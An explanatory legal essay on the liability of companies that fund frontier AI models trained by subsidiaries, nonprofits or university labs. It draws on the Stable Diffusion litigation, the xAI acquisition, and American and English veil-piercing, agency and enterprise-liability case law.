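# Liability for Frontier AI Models Trained Through Subsidiaries, Nonprofits and University Labs

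## How can a company have a frontier model trained by someone else?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that takes a very large amount of computing power to train. AI safety laws in California and New York set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations. A company can supply the money and chips for such a model and leave the training to a subsidiary, a nonprofit, a university group or another outside body. The outside body is a research intermediary, and the company is the funder.

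This separation matters when the model harms someone, because the intermediary that trained it may own almost nothing, and the funder, which has the money, will point out that it did not train the model. Whether the injured person can recover damages from the funder depends on what the funder and the intermediary each did in making the model and on the relationship between them.

### The steps of making a model

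Developers first gather data, usually text or images from the web, and secure computing power, usually thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. The network's weights are numbers that start out random, and during the training run, software adjusts them slightly each time the network processes more examples. Developers then fine-tune the model with a shorter round of training that shapes how it behaves, for instance whether it refuses dangerous requests. Finally, they release the model, either by publishing the weights so that anyone can download and run it, or by keeping the weights and letting customers send requests to their servers through a website or an API (a channel through which one program calls another).

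A different legal entity can carry out any of these steps, because the entities have to transfer very little to each other. A dataset can be a list of web links. Researchers can use a cluster of chips over the internet from another country. The finished model is a file, sometimes a small one.

### How Stable Diffusion came about

Almost every step in creating Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022, was handled by a different party. Getty Images, the stock-photo company, sued the London start-up Stability AI over it, so a judge had to work out who had done what. The High Court of Justice's judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), is the fullest record of the arrangement.

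The design came from CompVis, Professor Björn Ommer's research group at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich (LMU). In December 2021 Robin Rombach of that group, Patrick Esser of the company Runway and others published a paper on a way to generate images with less computation, and CompVis released code and weights the next day. Rombach then made an agreement with Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder and chief executive. Stability AI gave Rombach and a colleague access to a cluster of Amazon servers, on which they trained the new model.

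The data came from LAION, a nonprofit in Hamburg. Its LAION-5B dataset held 5.85 billion links to images with their captions, which LAION had selected from Common Crawl, another nonprofit's archive of the web. Stability AI had also donated server access to LAION. LMU Munich's news item *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022) credited Ommer's group with the algorithm and Stability AI with the servers.

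On 22 August 2022 the weights were published on CompVis's pages on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. The licence named Rombach, Esser "and contributors" as copyright owners. At the same time Stability AI offered the model through DreamStudio, a commercial website that ran it on Stability AI's servers. By October Mostaque put the number of DreamStudio users at more than 1.5 million. Rombach joined Stability AI that autumn as head of research, and in November the company released version 2.0 under its own name, having trained it from scratch.

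Stable Diffusion was not a frontier model. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reports that it was trained on a cluster of 4,000 Nvidia A100 chips over about a month. If every chip had run for thirty days at its rated peak of 312 trillion operations a second, the total would be about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the legal threshold. The same division of labour would work at a larger scale, though it would cost far more and a funder would probably want more in return.

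### Five arrangements

The simplest arrangement is a wholly owned subsidiary. The funder holds all the shares and picks the directors, but the subsidiary signs its own contracts and owes its own debts. When SpaceX bought xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, in February 2026, it kept xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary (Reuters, *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits*, 2026). The business took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026), but a new name does not by itself change which company owes what.

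A nonprofit has no shareholders, so a funder cannot own it. The funder can donate, as Stability AI did to LAION, and may get influence in return. A university lab is usually not a legal person, so the university employs the researchers and signs the contracts. The funder deals with the university or, as in Munich, directly with the researchers.

In a consortium, several organizations share the work through a joint entity, a contract or informal cooperation. Shortly before Stable Diffusion's launch, LAION's Christoph Schuhmann asked in a group chat whether the announcement would describe a "cooperative Stability-EAI-LAION-Compvis effort" (EAI is EleutherAI, an open-source research group). A cooperative effort is not itself a legal entity that can be sued, so a claimant has to work out which member did which part.

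The last arrangement is the spin-out, a new company formed when people or technology leave the funder, which keeps shares, a licence or both. I know of no clear example of a lab creating a spin-out to train a frontier model for it. The closest is Character.AI, a chatbot company founded by former Google engineers. The claims against Google over Character.AI's chatbots are based largely on Google's own role in the technology.

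### What ties a funder to a trainer

The legal form does not settle who runs the work. One parent leaves its subsidiary alone, another approves every purchase, and a donor with no shares may have more say than either. So the particular ties matter, and the best public inventory of them concerns developers that were independent on paper. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is a staff study of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic, based partly on confidential documents that the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the companies to hand over. It is a description, with no finding that anyone broke the law. Together with the Stable Diffusion record it gives these ties:

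- Money. By January 2025 the publicly reported investments were $13.75 billion from Microsoft, $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google. The developers had to spend a large portion of it on their investor's own cloud services.
- Computing power, at a discount in the deals that the FTC staff studied and as a gift in Munich.
- Seconded staff. Some of the agreements may let the partners place engineers inside each other's companies.
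- The choice of data and goals. For Stable Diffusion 2.0 a team at Stability AI made a subset of LAION's data for the training. For the first version, the evidence left open how far the company took a direct part in development.
- Board seats, or the weaker right to be consulted.
- A licence to the results. Cloud companies got access to their partners' intellectual property, in some cases with exclusive or preferential treatment. Stability AI needed no special terms, since CompVis's licence let anyone use the model commercially.
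- Custody of the weights. Whoever holds the only copy can alter the model or withdraw it. Users had downloaded the open version of Stable Diffusion more than 200,000 times by October 2022, and no one could call those copies back.
- A say over release, meaning when the model goes out, to whom and with what safeguards.

### Limited liability and the second defendant

Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose no more than they invested. If the company cannot pay its debts, its creditors bear the remaining loss. People who win damages in court are also creditors, but unlike a bank, they never chose to deal with the company and had no chance to ask for collateral.

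Suppose a model causes $1 billion of harm, spread evenly over 10,000 people who each lose $100,000. The entity that trained it has $5 million and no insurance. If all the victims sue and win, each gets $500 before legal fees. They bear the remaining $995 million themselves unless they can find someone else who is liable, so their lawyers will look for a defendant with more money.

The intermediary's limited assets also weaken its financial incentive to prevent harm. It cannot lose more than its $5 million, so a $6 million safety measure would never pay for itself, however much damage it prevented. Lawyers call such an entity judgment-proof. Economists have studied whether real firms behave this way, mostly in industries that handle hazardous materials.

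A funder can be held liable in two ways. One is derivative liability, which makes the funder liable for what the intermediary did because of the relationship between them. The claimant has to prove that the intermediary committed a wrong and that the relationship was close enough, for example that the subsidiary was a mere front (the ground for "piercing the corporate veil") or that it acted as the funder's agent. If the funder owns the intermediary, limited liability is an obstacle to such a claim. If the funder only donated money or chips to a university or nonprofit, it is protected instead by the more basic rule that people are not liable for what others do.

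Direct liability concerns the funder's own conduct. If its engineers chose the dangerous data, or it put the model on its own website without safeguards, the claimant can sue over that, and separate incorporation is no defence. But the claimant must show what the funder itself did, and the funder holds the documents that would show it. Joint liability, for procuring another's wrong or acting with them on a common plan, lies somewhere between the two.

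### Do these pipelines shield companies?

A little over a month after Stable Diffusion's release, the American writer and programmer Andy Baio published *AI Data Laundering*, the best-known statement of the argument that technology companies escape accountability by routinely using datasets and models from universities and nonprofits. His examples included Stable Diffusion and Meta's video generator, which was trained partly on clips that Oxford academics had scraped from the stock-footage site Shutterstock. The argument is that copyright law tends to treat research more leniently than commerce, so a noncommercial body gathers the material and trains the model, and the company that paid for it sells the result. When a photographer complains, the company can say that researchers collected the pictures, and the researchers can say that they were doing research.

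*AI Models' Link To Nonprofit Data Raises Fair Use Question* (Moreno, 2024) reports that AI developers told courts and the US Copyright Office that their use of material nonprofits had collected for academic use and given away was fair use. Lawyers whom Moreno interviewed doubted that the material's nonprofit origin would be enough to establish fair use. Meaghan Kent of Morgan Lewis thought courts could rule either way on whether commercial use defeats the defence, and Evan Gourvitz of Ropes & Gray thought that what a company does with the material matters more than whether it paid the nonprofit. Artists suing Stability AI alleged that LAION had engineers from Stability AI and Google and took money from Mostaque, who had called himself its "biggest backer".

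The reply to Baio is that the researchers had their own purposes. LAION and EleutherAI both said so in Stability AI's launch announcement, with LAION promising work that was "100% open. 100% free." Quotations in a funder's announcement are weak evidence, but the dates of the researchers' earlier work are stronger. CompVis had published its method and a working model before the agreement that produced Stable Diffusion, LAION had released its first large dataset in August 2021, and Common Crawl had been archiving the web since 2007. Free release also let other researchers take the model apart and improve it, and it gave Stability AI's competitors the same access that Stability AI had.

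That rules out the idea that the university was a front. Much of Baio's argument still holds, because a funder can gain legal distance from a project even when its researchers are sincere. Baio was worried about who answers for the result, and that question soon came up over something worse than copyright. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory confirmed that LAION-5B contained more than 1,000 links to verified child sexual abuse material. Salvaggio (2024), in *LAION-5B, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the Original Sin of Generative AI*, argued that the managers and engineers who build and deploy such systems should answer for them, and compared training on unchecked data to flying an airliner on experimental fuel.

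The High Court of Justice has since given a partial answer, holding that Stability AI was not directly liable for the first version of Stable Diffusion as downloaded from CompVis's pages. Getty had relied on messages in which Mostaque wrote of "our" model and of what "we" would release, and on Stability AI's links to the CompVis pages. The court read the messages as the way collaborators talk, and the links as merely telling people where to find the model. Paying for the computing power was not enough to make Stability AI directly liable. Even commissioning the work would not have been enough, because English law does not treat commissioning as committing copyright or trade mark infringement oneself.

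This was a success for the separation between funder and lab, but a narrow one. Getty had expressly given up any claim that Stability AI was jointly liable with CompVis, so the judge never decided the point on which a funder would be most exposed. Stability AI also accepted responsibility for the versions on its own platforms and for every later version in the case. Getty lost on copyright but won a limited trade mark ruling over watermarks in images from early versions that Stability AI had itself made available. Getty's copyright appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' commentary *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

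German courts have considered LAION's own copying in a separate case brought by a photographer. In the United States, the companies continue to face new claims. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* reported in July 2026 that a car-photography business had sued Stability AI, Runway and the art site DeviantArt in California.

There is still no proof that any known frontier lab chose an intermediary to avoid liability. The closest thing to it in the Stable Diffusion papers is a message from a Hugging Face engineer two weeks before release, suggesting different names for the academic model and the commercial service so that a scandal over one would not affect the other. His concern was public relations, and the name stayed the same.

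When SpaceX bought xAI, it kept the lab as a subsidiary. Reuters reported that this left xAI's debts and legal liabilities separate from SpaceX's while European authorities were investigating sexualised deepfakes made with Grok. A corporate lawyer told Reuters that such separation is "a key reason" to buy a business through a subsidiary. But the deal also saved tax and avoided early repayment of xAI's bonds. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and neither company commented. SpaceX was also buying a lab that already trained its own models, rather than sending its own training elsewhere. Despite the separation, SpaceX warned in a regulatory filing that the inquiries could expose SpaceX itself to "lawsuits, liability, and government action", including the loss of some markets, The Jerusalem Post reported in April 2026. It was unclear whether a ban would apply to the whole company or only to xAI.

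## When is a parent company liable for its subsidiary?

The default rule, limited liability, favours SpaceX. It protects a parent company like any other shareholder, even when the subsidiary has injured someone and cannot pay. In *Radaszewski v. Telecom Corporation* (1992), a truck-accident case in the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, Chief Judge Richard Arnold accepted that some injuries caused by a company would go uncompensated "even when its shareholders have plenty of money". He wrote that the states had knowingly allowed this to encourage people to do business through companies.

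The exception is veil piercing, where a court can disregard a company's separate legal status if the owner has abused it, and order the owner to pay what the company owes. Claimants have made this argument against the founders of Character.AI.

### The two-part test

The California Court of Appeal set out the state's version of the test in *Sonora Diamond Corp. v. Superior Court* (2000). First, the company and its owner must have such a unity of interest and ownership that they are not in reality separate. Second, treating the acts in question as the company's alone must lead to an inequitable result. Most states use a similar test. Missouri adds a third element, that the owner's misuse of control caused the claimant's loss. New York courts ask whether the owner used its domination to commit a "fraud or wrong", and they are still working out what that means. *Piercing the Corporate Veil*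 (Cohen, Flath and colleagues, 2026) discusses two recent appellate decisions on that element.

A claimant must prove both parts of the test. An owner who buys groceries from the company's account has failed to keep their finances separate from the company's, but if the company can pay its debts, nobody has suffered an injustice.

To decide whether the two were really separate, courts go through a list of factors. California's goes back to the California Court of Appeal's *Associated Vendors, Inc. v. Oakland Meat Co* (1962), in which a landlord tried and failed to collect rent from the people and the company behind its tenant. Delaware courts use a shorter list. Between them, the main factors are:

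- Mixed money, where the owner treats the company's cash as its own and nobody keeps proper accounts.
- Neglected formalities, such as missing board meetings and minutes, or an owner who gives orders without going through the directors.
- The same directors, officers, employees or offices.
- Too little capital for the business the company was set up to do, or insolvency.
- Siphoning, meaning that the owner takes out money it has no legal right to.
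- An owner who tells others that it will answer for the company's debts.
- A company that is only a shell or façade for its owner.

No factor alone settles the case, and a careful lawyer can deal with several of them in advance. A sole shareholder who simply takes the company's money risks personal liability, but according to Open Casebook's *Limited Liability* (2024), a chapter of an online law textbook, that shareholder may be able to get the same cash by declaring a dividend. The chapter describes the doctrine as "a remedy designed to prevent injustice in a system designed to facilitate injustice". Owners set up companies to avoid paying for some harms, so courts cannot always treat that aim as an abuse.

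### Why paying the bills is usually safe

Sonora Diamond is relevant to whether funding AI training can by itself make the funder liable, although the parent in that case did far more than provide money. Diamond, a Canadian holding company, formed Sonora Mining to make it easier to do business in California. In 1984 the subsidiary bought land for the mine from a school district, promising $2 million and a further $4 million over twenty years. The mine lost $52.5 million and ran out of ore in 1994. The payments stopped in 1997, after $2.6 million of the $4 million had been paid, and the district sued both companies.

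Diamond had lent its subsidiary, Sonora Mining, about $45 million without a written agreement, security or interest. Diamond's corporate secretary kept the subsidiary's books free of charge. Diamond's staff sometimes ordered transfers between the mine's accounts on Diamond letterhead, and its annual reports described Diamond as the mine's operator. By the end, Sonora Mining had a single director, who was also Diamond's chief financial officer.

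Diamond still won. The formal question was whether California courts had jurisdiction over a foreign parent, but the district's argument depended on the alter ego test and failed on the second part. The California Court of Appeal found no evidence of bad faith. The unpaid debt did not count as an injustice. Every veil-piercing case involves an unpaid debt, so the second part would mean nothing if that were enough. The loans did not count either, because Diamond had made them to keep the mine going and had deceived nobody. When a business loses money, its owner has to put in more or let it close. If putting in more made the owner liable for all the company's debts, owners would close struggling companies sooner, and the creditors would be no better off.

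The Fifth Circuit used the same reasoning in *Alberto v. Diversified Group, Inc.* (1995), a Texas case in which creditors tried to hold the parent of a failed company liable. The parent had put more than $4 million into the company. The money was too little and came too late to save it, but the court saw no injustice in that.

The school district had also had a chance to protect itself. It knew it was dealing with a subsidiary, and it asked for a mortgage-like security over the land but settled for a royalty on the gold. People injured by a product get no such chance, so the Southern District of New York's *Fletcher v. Atex, Inc.* (1994) is a closer comparison for AI. The claimants there blamed their carpal tunnel syndrome and similar injuries on keyboards made by Atex, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak.

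Kodak pooled the cash of its subsidiary Atex with its own in a centralised system, and its liability insurance covered Atex. Atex needed Kodak's approval for major capital spending, property leases and sales of stock, and Kodak employees sat on its board. The judge dismissed the claims against Kodak without a trial, and the federal appeals court in New York upheld the decision in 1995. The courts accepted that pooling cash was sound business practice and that a parent may approve its subsidiary's large expenditures. Atex ran its own daily affairs and kept up its corporate formalities, and only one Kodak director had sat on its board in eleven years. The claimants had found documents that wrongly described Atex as part of a Kodak division or as merged into Kodak, but the judge thought there were too few to show how the companies saw themselves.

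According to Open Casebook, cash pooling is usually harmless if the accounts record how much of the pooled money belongs to each company. Without those records, it becomes the mixing of funds that courts look for.

Under these cases, a parent can appoint the subsidiary's board, share officers with it, approve its budget and cover its losses without becoming liable for its debts, because parents generally do those things. If ordinary control were enough to create liability, limited liability would protect individual investors but hardly any parent companies. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court likewise refused to hold a parent liable merely for controlling a subsidiary that polluted. So paying for a subsidiary's entire training run does not by itself bring a funder any closer to liability for the subsidiary's debts.

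### Why missing capital is more dangerous

*Minton v. Cavaney*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1961, should worry a funder. A girl drowned in a public swimming pool, and her parents won a $10,000 judgment against Seminole, the company that ran the pool, but could not collect it. Seminole had never had substantial assets. It leased the pool and lost the lease when it failed to pay the rent.

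The parents then sought the money from the estate of Cavaney, a lawyer who had been a director of Seminole and its secretary and treasurer. Justice Roger Traynor wrote that owners are personally liable when they provide inadequate capital and take an active part in running the company. Seminole's owners had not tried to provide adequate capital, and there was enough evidence to treat Cavaney as an owner. But his estate had taken no part in the first lawsuit, so it was entitled to contest Seminole's negligence and the amount of damages from the beginning.

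A parent that wants its subsidiary to succeed will give it enough capital to operate and to survive the accidents that its business is likely to cause. In Radaszewski, the Eighth Circuit reasoned that if the parent provides almost none, a court may infer that it deliberately or recklessly created a business that would never pay the judgments against it. Courts that consider capital therefore look at the moment when the company was formed or greatly expanded. A shortage that develops later may only mean that the business is losing money, as Sonora Mining was.

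*Walkovszky v. Carlton*, decided by New York's highest court in 1966, concerned a pedestrian hit by a taxi that belonged to one of ten companies in which Carlton held shares. Each company had two cabs and carried $10,000 of liability insurance, the legal minimum. The pedestrian argued that Carlton had split up a single fleet so that people injured by one cab could not collect against the value of the rest.

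The majority held that the complaint did not state a case against Carlton personally. The complaint might have supported a claim that the ten companies were really one business, but to hold Carlton liable, the pedestrian had to allege that Carlton was running the cabs as his own personal business. The majority added that if the $10,000 insurance minimum was too low, the legislature could raise it. Judge Kenneth Keating dissented, writing that the owners had organised companies that could not meet liabilities certain to arise in the ordinary course of running taxis, and had drained the income as it came in. The pedestrian later rewrote his complaint, and the courts let that version proceed.

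Liability insurance can protect a parent even when its subsidiary is undercapitalised on paper, as Radaszewski shows. In August 1984, a truck driven by an employee of Contrux, a subsidiary of Telecom, hit Konrad Radaszewski's motorcycle and seriously injured him. Telecom had funded Contrux mostly with loans and had not paid for all the stock it received. It practically conceded that Contrux was undercapitalised on paper. But Contrux had $11 million of liability insurance, more than federal rules required of trucking companies.

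The trial judge thought insurance was irrelevant to whether a company had enough capital. The Eighth Circuit disagreed, because courts look at capital to find out whether a company can pay for the harm it causes, and insurance provides that ability at least as well as a healthy balance sheet. Contrux had apparently paid $17,000 for its first $1 million of cover and $5,480 for another $10 million. The insurer behind the $10 million later went bankrupt, but the court held that this made no difference, since nobody could have known in 1984 that it would happen. At most, Contrux had made a business mistake in choosing that insurer.

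Judge Gerald Heaney dissented and considered Contrux a shell. He pointed out that Telecom had started Contrux, a nationwide trucking company, with $25,000, though Contrux's equipment was worth at least $1 million. Telecom had also taken a mortgage on all of Contrux's tangible assets to secure its loans, which left little or nothing for anyone else. The majority's rule is more favorable to parent companies, but it gives them a strong reason to buy insurance, which is what an injured person needs.

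But owners can keep their limited liability even when their company has little capital and no insurance. In *Baatz v. Arrow Bar* (1990), reprinted in Open Casebook, a drunk driver seriously injured a couple on a motorcycle, who alleged that a bar in Sioux Falls had served him while he was drunk. The bar had no insurance for that risk, and its president testified that the family had incorporated on a lawyer's advice "as a shield against individual liability". South Dakota's Supreme Court refused to pierce the veil. The owners had put in $50,000 and personally guaranteed the bar's $150,000 purchase debt, and the couple had offered no evidence of how much capital such a bar needed. A claimant who alleges undercapitalisation has to prove how much capital would have been adequate.

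Courts can also apply a milder remedy, which is to repay the owners' loans to a company only after its other creditors have been paid. In *Costello v. Fazio* (1958), which appears in Open Casebook's *Limited liability*, two owners of a plumbing supply business converted about $45,600 of their capital into loans just before they incorporated it. That left $6,000 of capital in a company with annual sales of about $390,000. When it went bankrupt, the two owners claimed repayment alongside the suppliers. The federal appeals court ranked their claims behind those of the other creditors, without requiring proof of fraud. This could matter for a training subsidiary that runs on its parent's loans. If the parent had lent $500 million and the victims were owed $1 billion, a parent ranked equally with the victims would take a third of whatever was left.

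### Choosing the governing law

Fletcher was a New York case about injured workers, but the judge applied Delaware law because Atex was a Delaware corporation. To decide whether a company's owner is liable, American courts usually apply the law of the state where the company was formed. In *NetJets Aviation, Inc. v. LHC Communications, LLC*, the appeals court applied Delaware law to a Delaware company even though New York and Ohio law governed the contracts in dispute (Holland & Knight, 2009). A Texas federal court and the Fifth Circuit did the same in Alberto.

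One argument for applying the law of the state that charters a company is that this state grants its limited liability, so it has the strongest interest in deciding when the protection ends. Using one state's law also gives investors the same answer wherever the company does business. This is reasonable for a lender, who can look up the company before lending, but harder to justify to an accident victim.

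In practice, a funder can choose the rule by choosing where to incorporate the subsidiary. Even if its researchers and chips are all in California, a court will probably use the test of Delaware, Texas or Nevada if the subsidiary is incorporated there. Relying on this carries some risk, because the California Court of Appeal applied California's test to Sonora Mining, a Nevada corporation, without discussing Nevada's.

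Delaware's courts pierce the corporate veil only in exceptional cases, and they want the fraud or injustice to lie in the misuse of the company itself. Judges on the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, disagreed about how strict this is in practice in *Compagnie des Grands Hôtels d'Afrique S.A. v. Starwood Capital Group* (2024), a non-binding decision. The owner of a hotel in Casablanca had won an award of tens of millions of dollars against Woodman, the company that managed the hotel, but had received none of the money. The owner then sued the businesses behind Woodman, including its parent, Starman.

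Two of the hotel owner's arguments failed. It complained that Starman had used reassurances to keep it waiting, but nothing had stopped it from suing earlier. It also called Starman's later sale of Woodman a sham to escape liability, but Starman had not been liable before the sale either. The surviving argument concerned money leaving Woodman. After Woodman had become insolvent and Starman had stopped supporting it, Woodman made at least one payment to an affiliated company, which spared another Starman subsidiary from contractual penalties. There was evidence that Woodman did so despite the arbitrators' order to pay no third parties. Starman's earlier funding did not excuse the payment, because the court looked at when money left Woodman. The majority sent the claim back for further proceedings and stressed that the hotel owner still faced an arduous task.

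Judge Paul Matey dissented on this point. The majority thought that a judge could infer injustice from the usual factors, such as siphoning money from a company or giving it too little capital. Matey read Delaware law as requiring separate proof of injustice and a company that existed only to commit fraud. A training subsidiary that employs real researchers would almost never meet that standard, so his reading would protect nearly every funder. Under the majority's reading, a funder that strips its subsidiary of assets at the wrong moment could be held liable.

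Delaware law does not always protect a company's owner from liability. In NetJets, the sole member of LHC frequently withdrew the company's money for personal use and moved funds between it and his other companies. The appeals court ruled that the claim against him should go to trial.

Texas has written part of its rule into section 21.223 of its Business Organizations Code. An owner or affiliate is liable for a company's contractual obligations on an alter ego theory only if it used the company to commit actual fraud, primarily for its own direct personal benefit. The legislature wanted to undo *Castleberry v. Branscum* (1986), in which the Texas Supreme Court allowed piercing for conduct that was merely unfair.

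The actual-fraud requirement covers contracts and "any matter relating to or arising from" them, but not an ordinary tort claim by a stranger. Texas courts have generally continued to apply the looser Castleberry standard to such claims. A bystander harmed by a model could therefore have a better chance of holding the parent liable in Texas than a paying customer would, because the parent would try to connect the customer's claim to the terms of service. The same section also prevents anyone, including tort claimants, from relying on the company's failure to observe corporate formalities.

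Nevada's statute, NRS 78.747, covers any debt or liability, including torts. The claimant has to show that the owner influenced and governed the company, that the two were inseparable, and that treating them as separate would "sanction fraud or promote a manifest injustice". A judge, not a jury, decides the question. The Nevada Supreme Court was cautious even before the statute. In *Rowland v. Lepire* (1983), it refused to pierce the veil of a construction company that was undercapitalised and had little separate existence.

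California's wording is similar to Nevada's, and *Sonora Diamond* shows that a parent can win there comfortably. The states differ mainly in that California courts are more willing to send the question to trial, and claimants can cite *Minton*. In *Zoran Corp. v. Chen* (2010), a supplier claimed that Thomas Chen was the alter ego of seven companies that owed it money for components. The trial judge threw out the claim against Chen, but the California Court of Appeal revived it because the facts were open to dispute. The prospect of a trial helps claimants considerably, because a parent may prefer to settle.

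### The English rule

English law is narrower than any of these. In *Prest v Petrodel Resources Ltd* (2013), Yasmin Prest was divorcing Michael Prest, an oil trader, and sought houses that his companies owned. In the UK Supreme Court, Lord Sumption distinguished two kinds of case that judges had often treated as one.

In concealment cases, someone uses a company to hide what they are really doing. The court looks past the company to find the facts, then applies ordinary law to the person who acted or who really owns the property, without piercing the corporate veil. In evasion cases, a person already has a legal duty and deliberately uses a company to defeat it. The standard example is *Gilford Motor Co v Horne* (1933), in which a former managing director had promised not to solicit his old employer's customers and set up a company to solicit them for him. Only evasion justifies piercing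 the veil, and only when no other legal remedy would do.

Michael Prest had not used the companies to evade any duty to his wife, Yasmin, so the court did not pierce the corporate veil. She still received the houses because the court concluded that the companies held them in trust for her husband.

A company that sets up a training subsidiary before the model has hurt anyone is not evading an existing duty to the victims. The Court of Appeal accepted in *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), an asbestos case, that a corporate group may arrange its affairs so that liability for future activities falls on a particular subsidiary. This holds even if the subsidiary has little capital. The concealment principle could still help a claimant if the subsidiary existed mostly on paper and the parent's own staff had trained the model, because the court would then find that the parent itself had done the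 training.

### A training subsidiary without weights or cash

Suppose the uninsured trainer in the earlier example, whose model causes $1 billion of harm, is a Delaware subsidiary that its parent company set up with $5 million. The parent supplies chips from its own data centre, pays the subsidiary's bills each month, and owns the weights when training ends. The victims win a judgment against the subsidiary because it ignored an obvious danger in the training data. Can they collect from the parent?

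On the first part of the test, most of the victims' evidence would show conduct that is ordinary for a parent company. The parent chose the directors, approved the budget and paid for everything, as Kodak or Diamond might have. The subsidiary was more than a façade if it held board meetings, kept its own accounts and employed the researchers who did the work.

The missing weights look worse, since they are the most valuable thing the subsidiary produced. But much depends on how the parent came to own them. If a written contract gave the parent ownership from the start and paid the subsidiary a fair price for its work, the subsidiary never owned the weights. Contract researchers often work on such terms. If the subsidiary owned the weights and handed them over for nothing, the victims could argue that the parent had siphoned off its main asset. They might not even need to pierce the veil,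 because fraudulent-transfer law allows creditors to undo some transfers that an insolvent company made for less than fair value. The transfer would look worst if the parent moved the weights after the first complaints arrived.

The arrangement resembles a known technique for making a company judgment-proof. Open Casebook describes groups in which one company owns the assets and leases them to another, which does the risky work and pays regular dividends to keep its cash low. According to the textbook, a company that starts without enough capital may lose its liability protection.

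The parent's weakest point is that the subsidiary has only $5 million. The parent's monthly payments keep the subsidiary running but leave nothing for the people it injures, and the court in Costello distinguished between money for operating a company and money for compensating its victims. The parent would reply that nobody could have predicted harm on that scale, and that $5 million was plenty for a company whose only expenses were salaries. The victims would look for the parent's own risk assessments. If the parent had written before training began that the model might cause a disaster, it would struggle to argue that $5 million was enough for that risk.

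The taxi companies in Walkovszky had the minimum insurance the law required and Contrux had more, so both sets of owners could point to a public standard. American law sets no comparable minimum for companies that train AI models, so there is no obvious figure for how much insurance is enough. A policy as large as Contrux's would cover 1.1 per cent of the losses here, but buying one would still be evidence that the parent had not meant to leave victims with nothing.

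If there were a proper contract for the weights and a substantial insurance policy, the parent would probably win in Delaware. Without either, the claim would have a fair chance of reaching trial under the Third Circuit majority's approach, but very little chance under Matey's. In California, the victims could also cite Minton, where the pool company likewise leased what it needed and owned almost nothing. An English court would probably not pierce the corporate veil in either scenario.

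Owning the weights could also support an agency argument against the parent. In *Sonora Diamond*, the California Court of Appeal rejected a separate agency argument against Diamond because it was only an investor, with no mining business of its own. The court remarked that the answer might have been different if Diamond had owned the rights to the gold and used its subsidiary to mine and sell it. A parent that owns the weights and has its subsidiary train them is closer to that hypothetical owner. The remark is still a good answer to a parent that claims only to have invested, but it has limited authority because it concerned jurisdiction, and in *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014) the US Supreme Court rejected a similar test for bringing foreign parents into American courts.

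Agency may be the better claim. The Third Circuit also revived the hotel owner's agency claim, explaining that agency does not require total domination of the subsidiary. The claimant has to show that the parent controlled the particular wrongful act. If the parent's managers had told the subsidiary to use the dangerous data, the victims could rely on that instruction even if the subsidiary had kept careful minutes.

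## Can a group of affiliated companies be treated as one business?

Veil piercing and agency usually extend liability from a company to whoever controls it. In a corporate group, though, the valuable assets may belong to a sister company, which has the same parent as the company that trained the model but does not own or direct it. The pedestrian in Walkovszky faced this problem because most of the taxi fleet belonged to sister companies of the one whose cab hit him.

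When a court treats a group of affiliated companies as one business, lawyers call it enterprise liability. They also use that term for two doctrines that have nothing to do with corporate groups. An argument that confuses these meanings can make a funder look much more exposed to liability than it is.

### Three doctrines with one name

Single-enterprise liability makes affiliates pay each other's debts because they operate as one business. Companies are affiliates if one controls the other or both have the same controller.

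Industry-wide liability can apply when nobody can identify which manufacturer made the product that caused an injury. In *Hall v. E.I. Du Pont de Nemours & Co.* (1972), blasting caps had injured thirteen children in twelve accidents, and the children did not know which company had made each cap. They sued six manufacturers, nearly the whole American industry, along with the trade association. Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in New York, let the case proceed. He reasoned that if the companies had jointly controlled the risk, for example through a common practice of putting no warning on individual caps, each might have to prove that it had not made the cap. Someone harmed by an unidentified chatbot could try this argument against several AI developers. It would not help against a funder, because the claim depends on what competitors did together, not on who funded whom.

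Participation liability is a doctrine of product law. A company that plays a large enough part in bringing a defective product to market can be liable as if it had sold the product, even if it owns no shares in the manufacturer. The doctrine is therefore especially relevant to a funder that has deliberately avoided owning the trainer.

### Berle's proposal

Adolf Berle, a Columbia law professor, made the classic case for single-enterprise liability in *The Theory of Enterprise Entity* (1947). He argued that the state treats a company as a legal person because it is a real business with its own capital and activity. If the owners split one business into several companies, none of which could survive alone, the legal entities no longer match the business. Berle thought courts should then work out what the actual business includes and let its creditors claim against all of its assets. He believed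 many judges were already doing this under vaguer names such as "alter ego" and "instrumentality".

Under the theory that affiliated companies are one business, a sister company can be held liable as easily as a parent, and the structure of the business is enough, without proof of misconduct. American courts have been fairly willing to hold sister companies liable, but nearly all still require proof that somebody abused the corporate structure.

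### California: one business plus an injustice

The usual starting point is *Las Palmas Associates v. Las Palmas Center Associates* (1991), a California Court of Appeal opinion by Nott. The dispute concerned the sale of a shopping centre in Rancho Mirage and a promise to guarantee two tenants' rents. Hahn Devcorp, the general partner of the business that built the centre, was a wholly owned subsidiary of Ernest W. Hahn, Inc., according to Quimbee's brief on the case.

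The court endorsed the idea that companies that pool their resources for a common business purpose can be liable for each other's debts, much as partners are. It reasoned that people who run several companies as one should not be able to rely on the companies' legal separation when they commit fraud. According to Plaintiff Magazine's *Using the Single-Enterprise Doctrine to hold sister corporations liable*, California courts now apply the ordinary two-part alter ego test to a group of affiliates instead of a company and its owner. A claimant who cannot show an injustice therefore still loses.

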